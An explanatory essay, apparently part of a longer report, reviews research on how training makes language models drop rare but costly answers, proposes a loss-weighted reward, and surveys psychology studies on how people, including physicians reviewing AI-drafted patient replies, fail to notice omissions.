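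Some of this loss may be avoidable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a hybrid that uses both a model from before reinforcement learning and one from after it at every step of an answer. On competition mathematics problems, the hybrid was about as accurate on a single attempt as a mixture that used one model or the other for each whole answer. But with 256 attempts at a problem, the hybrid was more likely to solve it at least once.

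### Asking for several answers

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five answers with a probability for each. The user can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 10 percent. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. If asked for one joke, it tells the most familiar one, but if asked for several jokes with probabilities, it gives a range of jokes because that is the typical reply to such a request.

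In creative writing, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. For jokes, most of the benefit came from asking for a list. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the jokes' variety at 1.83 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a plain list of five, and 3.01 when it added probabilities to the list. The probabilities mattered more for poems, which were rated 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 under the same three conditions.

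The results also conflict for questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state". Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling covered more of the correct answers than a plain list did, with almost no wrong ones. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little or no advantage over asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to a set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the correct ones when asked for all the answers, 87.2 percent when also asked for probabilities, and 77.6 percent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4, 93.8 and 89.3 percent.

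Neither paper tests whether a model will name a cause that is unlikely but possible. Every US state is an equally correct answer when a model is asked to name one. The probabilities in verbalized sampling also describe how typical an answer is. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the 50 states, they closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. If the same holds for outages, a model will give a high probability to causes that people often write about, even if other causes are more common. Asking for causes with a probability below 10 percent might still bring up the expired certificate, because the limit excludes the faulty release. But it could just as easily bring up dozens of causes that aren't worth the engineer's time.

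Stratified decoding, which Chen, Lin and colleagues tested on the genetic puzzles, prompts the model for rules with exactly one logical operator, then exactly two, and so on, so it can't use all its proposals on simple rules. No model found a complex rule with ordinary prompts. With stratified prompts, Grok-4 found 17.2 percent of the complex rules, and three other models found 3.4 percent each. The reported percentages fit a valid set of 78 rules, 29 of them complex, which would mean Grok-4 found five complex rules and the other three models found one each.

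| Model | Coverage with ordinary prompts | Coverage with stratified prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.2% | 28.2% |
| Grok-4 | 33.3% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.6% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17.9% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3% | 5.1% |

Four models improved and three got worse, including the two that had done best with ordinary prompts. The researchers also gave the models some help by using the true valid set to decide how many proposals to request at each level. An engineer could copy the idea by asking separately for network, storage and security causes, but would have to guess how many to request in each category.

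### Training a model to write a list

Puri and colleagues changed the reward. Their model writes K different answers in one reply, and its reward is the number that appear in a reference set of correct answers. If it repeats an answer, it earns nothing. In a second version, the model also gives a confidence q for each answer, and the reward becomes

reward = number of correct answers − (1/K) × sum of (q − c)²

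where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is a Brier score, a standard penalty for misplaced confidence. Suppose a model lists three diagnoses and the first two are correct. With confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the penalty is (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.10, so the reward is 1.90. With a confidence of 0.9 for all three, the penalty is 0.28 and the reward is 1.72.

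The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset that pairs patients' symptoms with a list of plausible diagnoses. The table shows the version without confidences. The single-answer model answered three times, except in the second row, where it wrote three diagnoses in one reply.

| Reward in training | Request | Correctness score | Accuracy of one chosen answer |
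|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | One diagnosis, three times | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| One answer | Three diagnoses at once | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Several answers | Three diagnoses at once | 0.79 | 0.42 |

Changing the request raised the correctness score by 0.05, and changing the training added another 0.12. Accuracy had already fallen from 0.50 to 0.42 when the single-answer model wrote a list, so the new reward may not have caused the drop. The multi-answer model used 677 tokens for three diagnoses instead of 1,191. In a test with 30 answers per case, it averaged about eight different diagnoses, compared with about four for the single-answer model.

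The paper defines its correctness score inconsistently. The table calls it the average number of correct answers per set, but the formula divides that number by K. On programming tasks the score reaches 1.38, and a share can't exceed 1. A score of 0.79 could mean that 79 percent of the listed diagnoses were correct, or that a list of three contained an average of 0.79 correct diagnoses. Either way, the score doesn't measure coverage, because it doesn't depend on how many correct diagnoses the list leaves out.

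One case in the paper shows the difference between precision and coverage. A 61-year-old man with heart failure and lung disease is coughing up blood and has a fever and stabbing chest pain. The reference set has nine entries, including pneumonia, tuberculosis, a lung tumour and a possible heart attack. Both versions of the multi-answer model listed pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), pneumonia and tuberculosis. Only pneumonia and tuberculosis are in the reference set, so precision is 67 percent (two of three) but coverage is 22 percent (two of nine). Both versions omitted the possible heart attack, which is probably the most urgent entry in the set.

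This omission is consistent with the reward. The expected number of correct answers in a list is the sum of each answer's probability of being correct, so a model maximizes it by listing the K most likely answers. Puri and colleagues say their models learn to do this. Adding the Brier score does not change the ranking. If a model states the true probability p of an answer, that answer contributes p − p(1 − p)/K to the expected reward, which always increases with p. A diagnosis with a 30 percent chance of being correct therefore adds more to the expected reward than one with a 2 percent chance, however dangerous the second one is.

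### Rewards for variety

Other methods reward answers for being different from one another. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, use tasks whose reward has several parts, such as the separate tests that a program must pass. The model writes a set of answers, and the training procedure draws random weights for the parts and scores the set by its best answer under those weights. Averaged over many draws, the reward is

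reward = average over random weights w of (highest value of w · r among the answers)

where r is the list of scores that an answer earns on the parts, and w · r is their weighted total.

Suppose that answer A scores 1 on one test and 0 on another, answer B does the reverse, and answer C scores 0.6 on both. If the tests have equal weight, C scores 0.6 overall and A and B score 0.5 each, so ordinary training would push the model towards repeating C. Under the new reward, three copies of C still get 0.6, but A and B together get 0.75, because one of them scores 1 on whichever test has more weight. All three answers together get 0.76.

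The researchers compared this method with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The table shows the best score from 3 attempts and from 30, on reading questions that require linking several facts and on mazes with competing goals.

| Training | Reading: 3 attempts | Reading: 30 attempts | Mazes: 3 attempts | Mazes: 30 attempts |
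|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.423 | 0.341 | 0.714 |
| GRPO | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Multi-answer reward | 0.599 | 0.633 | 0.420 | 0.436 |
| Reward for the best of several attempts | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.526 | 0.577 |
| Vector Policy Optimization | 0.742 | 0.832 | 0.512 | 0.593 |

Extra attempts added almost nothing after GRPO training but kept helping after Vector Policy Optimization. On the mazes, though, the untrained model did better with 30 attempts than any trained model, so even training for variety lost some useful answers. Vector Policy Optimization also did worse than GRPO when a programming model had only one attempt. It helped little when the parts of the reward mostly agreed, because the same answer is then best under almost any weighting of those parts.

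Darling, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, doesn't need a reward with several parts. A second model sorts the answers to a prompt into groups with the same meaning, and the reward for each answer is

reward = quality × share of the other answers that have a different meaning

If two of four jokes make the same pun and the other two are unrelated, the two that share the pun each have a diversity of 2/3 and the others each have a diversity of 1. The formula multiplies diversity by quality, so a worthless answer scores zero however unusual it is.

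Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO cut its number of distinct answers on a test of novelty from 5.28 to 2.08, while training it with Darling raised the number slightly, to 5.49. Darling also scored higher than GRPO on quality. A 70-billion-parameter model gave 2.95 distinct answers before training, 2.31 after GRPO and 4.26 after Darling. When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the larger model named Amazon every time before training. After training, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

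*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) groups a model's attempts at a problem by strategy and, during training, gives more weight to correct strategies that few attempts used. *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to propose several solutions and then select one, with a reward for diversity that grows during training.

### Rare answers and costly omissions

These methods can make a model give answers it seldom gave before, but a rare answer may not be one that would be harmful to miss. Suppose a model usually names the faulty release as the cause. Darling would give the expired certificate and the failing disk the same diversity bonus if each were mentioned once. Only the quality score could separate them, and a scorer that rates causes by how plausible they sound might rate the disk higher. Vector Policy Optimization could favour the certificate if part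 of the reward measured the harm from missing a cause, but its developers did not test it on lists of causes.

*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what happens to dangerous hypotheses in training. The researchers used records of 154,834 emergency visits that ended in a hospital admission. Models listed diagnoses based on the information available at admission, and the researchers compared these with the diagnoses billed for the visit. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to reproduce the recorded diagnoses. It scored an F1 of 0.51 on the main test, compared with 0.40 for the best model without this training.

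The order changed when they counted only six conditions that need urgent treatment, including heart attack, sepsis and stroke:

| | Share of recorded urgent conditions listed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 25–28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 25–28% |
| Experienced clinician | 78% | 44% |
| Small model trained on recorded diagnoses | 54% | 78% |

The trained model listed about 1.2 diagnoses per patient, close to the average of 1.4 in the records, while the clinician listed 2.6. A doctor may suspect a heart attack, test for it and rule it out, and it will not appear on the bill. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that training on such records "rewards silence" when a diagnosis is still unconfirmed. The trained model found 85 percent of the urgent diagnoses that the early evidence already supported, more than any other system, but it mostly missed dangers that were still uncertain.

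The untrained models therefore readily listed the dangerous hypotheses, along with many that the patient turned out not to have. Claude raised an urgent diagnosis for 46 of 200 patients, although only 14 of the 200 had one on record. Some of the alerts that matched no recorded diagnosis may still have been reasonable. The clinician and two of the untrained models were scored on smaller samples, so the exact differences are uncertain.

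### A reward weighted by loss

A reward could instead depend on the harm that a list prevents. The following formula is a sketch, not a tested method:

reward = loss avoided by listing the true cause − burden × number of causes listed

If the true cause isn't on the list, the first term is zero. On average, each listed cause then adds its probability times its loss, minus the burden, so the model gains from listing exactly those causes that pass the expected-loss rule for briefings. With a burden of 5 minutes per cause, the outage example gives:

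| Cause | Probability | Loss if missed | Expected reward for a correct entry | Expected loss-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | 30% | 10 minutes | 0.30 | −2 |
| Expired certificate | 2% | 500 minutes | 0.02 | +5 |
| Cut cable | 0.1% | 500 minutes | 0.001 | −4.5 |

A reward that counts correct entries ranks the backup first. The reward weighted by loss favours only the certificate, and the burden discourages the model from padding the list with causes like the cut cable.

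Several medical systems already use parts of this idea. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) defines a loss for omitting diagnoses from a list, with each diagnosis counted by its weight in a reference list times its severity. Suppose three diagnoses have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is five times as severe as the others. Omitting the third gives a loss of 0.5 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.36, compared with 0.1 without the severity factor. This loss is very close to what the sketch requires, but the system uses it to plan which questions to ask a patient.

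*Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) compares two models that learned to choose questions and differed only in whether they were trained with severity weights. The model trained with the weights scored lower on a measure of severe errors (0.0435 versus 0.0690) and had higher overall accuracy (93.1 versus 91.3 percent). Each model was trained only once, but the result suggests that attention to severe cases need not reduce accuracy.

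*MedGuardBench* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to classify medical cases. The reward subtracts 1.0 when the model calls an unsafe case safe and only 0.3 for each unnecessary flag. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to conduct an interview. Its reward subtracts 2.0 if the model settles on a narrow diagnosis without asking about the main alternatives, the same penalty as for an invented statement. Both rewards penalize omissions, but none of these four systems trains a model to write a list of hypotheses in which the penalty for each omission matches the harm it would cause.

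Such training would need many labelled cases. Listing the certificate saves 495 minutes in the 2 percent of outages where it is the cause and wastes 5 minutes in the rest. The average gain is 5 minutes, but the standard deviation is 70. The average gain would be two standard errors above zero only after about 800 outages. For a cause with a probability of 0.1 percent and a loss of 10,000 minutes, which has the same average gain, that would take about 16,000 outages. Few companies have records of that many. Simulated cases could supplement the records, but somebody would have to think of a cause before simulating it.

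The model would also have to learn small probabilities accurately, which the usual measures of calibration hardly test. Suppose an expired certificate has a 2 percent probability of being the cause, but a model states 0.1 percent. This error reduces the expected Brier score reward by only 0.019², or about 0.0004, and by a third of that in a list of three. Stating 90 percent for a cause with a true probability of 70 percent reduces it by 0.04, about a hundred times as much. Yet the first error changes the decision by making the certificate seem no longer worth listing. Puri and colleagues also report calibration by sorting confidences into ten groups, which puts 0.1 percent, 2 percent and 9 percent in the same group.

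Their models also left too little probability for unlisted answers. In the case of the man coughing up blood, the three confidences of 45, 35 and 20 percent added up to 100, like those in the outage briefing. On trivia questions with missing information, the model's lists contained the right answer less than 30 percent of the time, but its confidences still tended to add up to 100 percent. Puri and colleagues hoped that training with the Brier score would correct this, but it did not. A logarithmic score would penalize near-zero probabilities much more heavily. In the certificate example, stating 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent would add about 0.04 to the expected penalty, although a single surprise could produce an enormous one.

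Padding remains a risk under most of these rewards. The multi-answer prompt requires exactly K answers, so a model must add implausible ones when fewer than K are plausible. Under Darling, an answer of quality 0.9 that shares its meaning with five of the seven others earns 0.9 × 2/7 ≈ 0.26, less than the 0.3 earned by a unique answer of quality 0.3. The loss-weighted reward limits padding only if the losses are realistic. If a cautious developer set the loss at 5,000 minutes for every cause, the model would be rewarded for listing any cause with a probability above 0.1 percent. But if the developer's records contained no outage confirmed to be caused by an expired certificate, the model would lose 5 minutes every time it listed that cause and would learn to leave it out.

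## How well people notice what a list or a draft leaves out

Until models are trained to list unlikely but serious causes, someone has to notice when one is missing. In the 1970s, psychologists tested whether readers could do this. Most did badly, even when they were told that the list was probably incomplete.

### A car that won't start

The best-known experiment uses a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published it in 1978 and described it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw a shortened tree with only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". In the instructions, the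 researchers warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

Students who saw a short tree should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The table gives the average estimates in percent, with the number of students in brackets.

| Branch | Full tree (93) | First short tree (29) | Second short tree (26) |
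|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *What "all other problems" should have received* | | *46.8* | *61.1* |

Students who saw the full tree gave 39 of their 100 points to the three branches missing from the first short tree. Among students who saw that short tree, "all other problems" gained only about 6 of those 39 points, or 16 percent. In the second group, it gained 28 percent of the missing branches' points. The rest went to the branches that the students could see. In the first group, those branches kept their proportions, with the battery getting half of the named branches' total in both the full and the short tree.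 The students seem to have divided almost all 100 points among the causes on the page, much as the outage briefing divided 100 percent among a faulty release, too many connections and a failing disk.

A second experiment gave the same result. People who saw a short tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. That effect could matter more than the first in a report about whether something will go wrong, because leaving out some of the ways a system can fail may make the whole system look safer.

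The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" an average of 6.0 percent. Sixteen saw the first short tree and gave it 21.5 percent, when it should have received 44.1. The mechanics therefore moved 41 percent of the missing branches' share to "all other problems", compared with the students' 16 percent for the same tree, so I think Slovic and colleagues are a little harsh in describing them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. But a few unusual answers could shift an average over 13 or 16 people, so the size of the mechanics' advantage is uncertain.

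The target figures come from people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment shows that the layout of a list greatly changes people's estimates, but either layout could produce the more accurate estimates for real cars.

### Three explanations

Fischhoff and his colleagues attributed the result to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Seeing a branch brings examples to mind. Students who see no ignition branch have to think of ignition faults unprompted, and any they miss add nothing to their estimate for "all other problems".

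There are at least two other possible explanations. One is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. A student who thinks of a corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor could count it under the starting system when shown the full tree. If that branch is missing, the student may count it under the battery instead of under "all other problems", without having forgotten any cause. The other is credibility. Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree named all the important causes, in which case it is reasonable for them to give "all other problems" a low figure.

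Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether credibility, availability and ambiguity explain why people underestimate the likelihood of causes left out of a fault tree. They varied how credible the cover story was, asked people separately to come up with causes of the fault, and had people sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to such estimates. Ambiguity added to the problem wherever the tree's designer could not remove it from the causes or the categories. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, although people had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain.

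Trust in the author did not explain why readers underestimated missing causes, so warning them that an unreliable language model wrote the report may not correct this error. If the missing causes simply don't come to mind, the warning doesn't help readers think of them.

People also overrate how complete their own lists are, as Mehle found in a 1982 experiment on possible causes of car faults. Something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains have trouble imagining floods that have never happened, and tend to prepare for losses no greater than those from the largest recent flood.

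Conversely, availability can make a remote possibility seem likelier than the evidence warrants once someone names it. Researchers who publicly raised the hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, soon regretted it. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and for much of the debate people forgot that they were hypothetical.

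### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general theory of these effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

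P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose that somebody unpacks A by naming its parts, A₁ and A₂. The event is unchanged, but its support stays the same or goes up:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

If an engineer's support is 6 for "a faulty release" and 2 for "something else", the judged probability of something else is 2 ÷ 8, or 25 percent. Suppose a colleague then rewrites "something else" as "an expired certificate, a changed firewall rule, or any other cause", and the engineer's support for these parts is 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The support for something else rises to 4, and its judged probability rises to 4 ÷ 10, or 40 percent. The judged probability of a faulty release falls from 75 to 60 percent without any new evidence. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the predictions that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it.

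The theory also explains why separate judgements often add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose there are three possible causes, each with a support of 1. Someone who judges the first compares it with "one of the others", which might have a support of only 1.5, rather than 2, because the other two causes aren't named separately. The first cause then gets a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 40 percent. If the other two are judged the same way, the total is 120 percent. When there are only two possibilities, each is the only alternative to the other, so the judgements add up to 100 percent, as the experiments also found.

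The car experiment can be used to estimate how much support a set of causes loses when they are grouped under a single entry. If people divide 100 points in proportion to support, the ratio between two shares equals the ratio between their supports. In the full tree, "all other problems" and the branches missing from the first short tree together received 0.88 points for every point given to the other three branches combined. In that short tree, "all other problems" covered the same causes but received 0.16 points for every point given to those three branches.

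| Group | Ratio with the causes spelled out | Ratio as one entry | Support that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first short tree | 0.88 | 0.16 | 19% |
| Students, second short tree | 1.57 | 0.29 | 19% |
| Mechanics, first short tree | 0.79 | 0.27 | 35% |

The two groups of students saw completely different branches, yet the loss was the same. With fewer than 30 students in each group, the match may be partly luck. But it suggests why intuition is a poor guide to the probability of "something else". Suppose an engineer would give the unlisted causes of an outage a combined 15 percent if somebody spelled them out. At the students' rate, the engineer would give "something else" about 3 percent, and at the mechanics' rate about 6 percent.

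Those figures may be too optimistic for a typical briefing. The students estimated how many failures out of every 100 had each cause. Tversky and Koehler found that the total exceeds 100 percent by more when people judge the probability of a single event, as the reader of a briefing on one outage would, than when they estimate frequencies. They also found that the excess grows when the evidence is compatible with the hypotheses. The servers' failure to connect fits nearly every cause on the engineer's list, so each cause could seem more likely when the engineer considers it alone.

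The spelled-out version may also be wrong. If people overrate what they see in detail, the 46.8 percent used as the target in the car experiment could be too high. A model that padded a briefing with thirty-seven far-fetched causes could lead an engineer to doubt, for no good reason, that the faulty release was to blame. Support theory describes how the length and detail of a list affect people's judgements, but an evaluator still needs outside data, such as a company's records of past outages, to determine what the probabilities should have been.

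### Readers who know that half the case is missing

In the car experiment, students could only guess at what the tree lacked. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, made the gap obvious. They gave 137 students summaries of six legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The jurors were other participants who had read the background to the case and the arguments for both sides. Some students saw the same material, while others saw only the background or the background with one side's arguments. The instructions repeatedly told the students who saw less that the jurors had seen more than they had.

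The missing arguments were also easy to guess. In one case, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for refusing to stop interviewing employees on the shop floor, and the representative sued for false arrest. The background mentioned that the union's contract allowed the store to restrict interviews and that the store had never enforced this term before. A student who read only the representative's arguments had every fact needed to work out the store's reply.

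The students still leaned towards the side they had read. On average, they predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading only the defendant's, while fully informed students predicted 11.3. Those who had read one side were also slightly more confident. Asked for a range they were 90 percent sure contained the true number, they gave ranges that averaged 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for the fully informed. Over the six cases, students with partial information grew more confident, while those with full information grew less confident.

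Partial information did not always make the predictions less accurate. Students who had read only the defendant's side were as accurate as those who had read both sides, because students generally overestimated support for the plaintiff, and the defendant's arguments offset this. Those who had read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate.

When actors presented longer arguments on video to another 203 students, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about 3 votes to 5. The gap was also larger when both sides had strong arguments. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a partial briefing, because a missing explanation is most likely to change the decision when the competing explanations are about equally strong.

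Asking students about the missing arguments removed most of the bias. In the last experiment, students read one side's arguments in each of two cases, and half of them first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. The gap between the one-sided groups was 2.7 votes for students who were asked this question and 7.1 for those who were not. Those who were asked expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker on average, so the rest had apparently overlooked the other side more than dismissed it.

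Someone who has read only the plaintiff's side of a legal dispute knows that the defendant has arguments too, and can think about them before seeing any. By contrast, someone who reads a briefing with three possible causes doesn't know whether there is a fourth, let alone what it would be, so it is much harder for them to judge how strong the missing causes are.

### Feeling well enough informed

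Most readers of an AI summary are not reminded that other people have seen more information. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher studied this situation in *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024) with 1,261 Americans recruited online. Participants read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school. The control group's article had three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The other participants read only the neutral point and the three arguments for one side, and were not told that anything was missing.

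In the control group, 55 percent recommended a merger. About 88 percent of people who had read only the arguments for merging recommended it, as did about 23 percent of those who had read only the arguments against. Yet the people with half the arguments felt just as strongly as the control group that their information was adequate and that they were competent to decide. They were also more confident that their recommendation was the best one, at 71 on a scale from 0 to 100 compared with 65 for the control group. An earlier experiment by the same team gave similar results.

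The adequacy scale asked whether the information was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy, as well as whether there was enough of it. Three true arguments can be just as believable as six, so equal scores on this scale don't quite prove that people thought they had the whole story. Participants' ratings of how far they still had questions about the school's situation are better evidence. These averaged close to the middle of the scale whether people had seen half of the arguments or all of them, so their sense of having unanswered questions didn't indicate how much was missing.

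Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people who had half the arguments had no way of knowing about the rest. This is true and makes the result less surprising, but anyone who reads a briefing without the source documents is in the same position. The scenario was invented and the participants had no stake in the school, so people might read more critically when a decision affects them.

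The effect was reversible, at least for a topic on which nobody had strong opinions. Some of the participants, who had not noticed that arguments were missing, later read a second article that supplied them. Most kept their original recommendation, but enough changed it that overall support for a merger became about the same as in the control group. These participants' confidence fell from 71 to 67.

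### Doctors who review AI drafts

Unlike these readers, reviewers have the job of finding what is wrong with a text before it goes out. Hospitals now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages on online portals, and a doctor is supposed to correct each draft before sending it. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues, who also tested the two AI scribes, gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises the results.

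Four of the 18 drafts, or 22 percent, were faulty. On average, the physicians failed to correct 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 physicians dealt with all four. After review, an average physician would still have sent between two and three faulty replies, or about 15 percent of the 18.

The physicians must have missed all four faulty drafts at nearly the same rate. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each draft, which makes at least 52 misses out of a possible 80, and the average of 66.6 percent corresponds to about 53. The drafts with omissions therefore can't have been much harder to correct than the ones with false statements. However, four drafts and 20 physicians are far too few to show that the two kinds of error are equally hard in general. Even for a single draft, 13 misses out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 43 and 82 percent.

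The researchers judged success by whether the physician's edits had removed the error. A physician who rewrote a draft for some other reason could get credit for correcting an omission without noticing it, so the true rate of noticing may be lower than one in three. The patients were simulated, though, and a physician might take more care with a real one.

Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75 percent that they were safe to use and 70 percent that they were accurate. These opinions are understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. But a physician who held them would have little reason to search the next draft for a gap, and a reviewer who misses most errors gets no feedback that would lower that trust.

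Reviewers do much better on some other drafts. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Speech recognition errors are often wrong words, which tend to make a sentence look odd. The review suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. It also reports that careful editing took clinicians in one simulation an average of 4.5 minutes per draft note.

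Editing can even remove things that belong in a text, as it may have done in the discharge notes from Seoul. Deleting a sentence is easier than thinking of a missing one, and someone who edits mainly for length and style will delete more than they add.

The order in which reviewers read material may also matter. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four products, with customer reviews and an Amazon-style AI summary. Some summaries were favourable, and others were unfavourable rewrites of them. The summary influenced people's opinions more when they read it before the reviews than after. The reviews had a similar influence in either order. People said they found the reviews more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them.

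The researchers didn't ask anyone to find omissions, and an opinion about a dog leash is not a medical judgement. Still, a doctor who reads an AI draft before the patient's message is like a shopper who reads the summary before the reviews. Reading the reviews partly corrected shoppers' first impressions, which suggests that reading the source after the draft still helps. But people don't always read the source. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw AI summaries of search results were less likely to click on the links below them. In another study they cite, AI summaries of online arguments made polarised discussions look balanced, so a reader who saw only the summary would have no cue that it had left out the division.

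### Planted errors in scientific papers

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues tested about 600 of the journal's reviewers on three papers that each contained nine major errors. The reviewers reported an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, and short training courses made little difference to how many they found in the later ones.

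These averages are 25 and 29 percent, not far below the physicians' 33 percent for AI drafts. The similarity may be a coincidence, since reviewers don't always report the errors they notice, and one who finds a fatal flaw has good reason to recommend rejection and stop looking. But in Schroter's experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who didn't, which suggests that stopping early doesn't explain all the misses.

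Neither average separates errors in the text from omissions. Schroter's reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. The paper describes the flawed procedure, and medical reviewers learn to check for this flaw in every trial. They may have caught it so often because it was on the page or because they were trained to look for it, and the experiment can't show which.

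### The list an expert carries

In the experiments on car faults and lawsuits, people seemed hardly to notice what was missing. But the physicians corrected omissions about as often as factual errors, although they didn't correct either very often. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Students in the car experiment had to put a number on all the missing causes at once, whereas physicians only had to repair one reply. Someone could easily do one and fail at the other. For example, an engineer might say that a list of three causes is probably missing something and still be unable to name the certificate.

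Expertise may also help people notice omissions. A physician reading a reply to a patient with chest pain knows that it should say when to seek emergency care, and can check the draft against a mental list of such points instead of searching for whatever might be missing. A student who has never repaired a car has no such list for the ignition system.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The mechanics moved more of the missing share to "all other problems" than the students did. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a study of shortened fault trees, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they too failed to adjust completely. This makes it less likely that the mechanics' small advantage in the 1978 experiment was due to chance.

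But knowing what belongs in a text isn't enough to notice when it's missing. The physicians surely knew what a safe reply looks like, yet they missed two faulty drafts in three. The students who predicted the jury's votes had all the facts they needed to construct the other side's case, but most of their bias disappeared only when somebody asked them about that case. In both experiments, people seem to have had the relevant knowledge without applying it to the text. If so, reviewers can find only the omissions their expertise covers, and how many of those they find depends on how they read. To test this cleanly, researchers could leave out of the same drafts some items that are on every expert's list and some that aren't, then compare how often reviewers catch each kind of omission with and without a prompt to consult the list.

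Experts' lists also leave things out. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which professionals overlooked a route to disaster, and many of these routes lay between the components that a specialist would normally check. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables that controlled the safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. An engineer who checked each cooling system or each part of the aircraft in turn could have found nothing missing or wrong. These cases suggest looking for omissions in how the items on a list affect each other, but because they were selected as failures, they don't show how often experts overlook such things.

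Experts may also be more inclined to reject a hypothesis that is not on their own list. Gentner and Collins studied the "lack-of-knowledge inference", in which people treat never having heard of something as evidence that it is false. In their experiments, people were more certain of this inference when the claim was important and when the person who had never heard of it was an expert.

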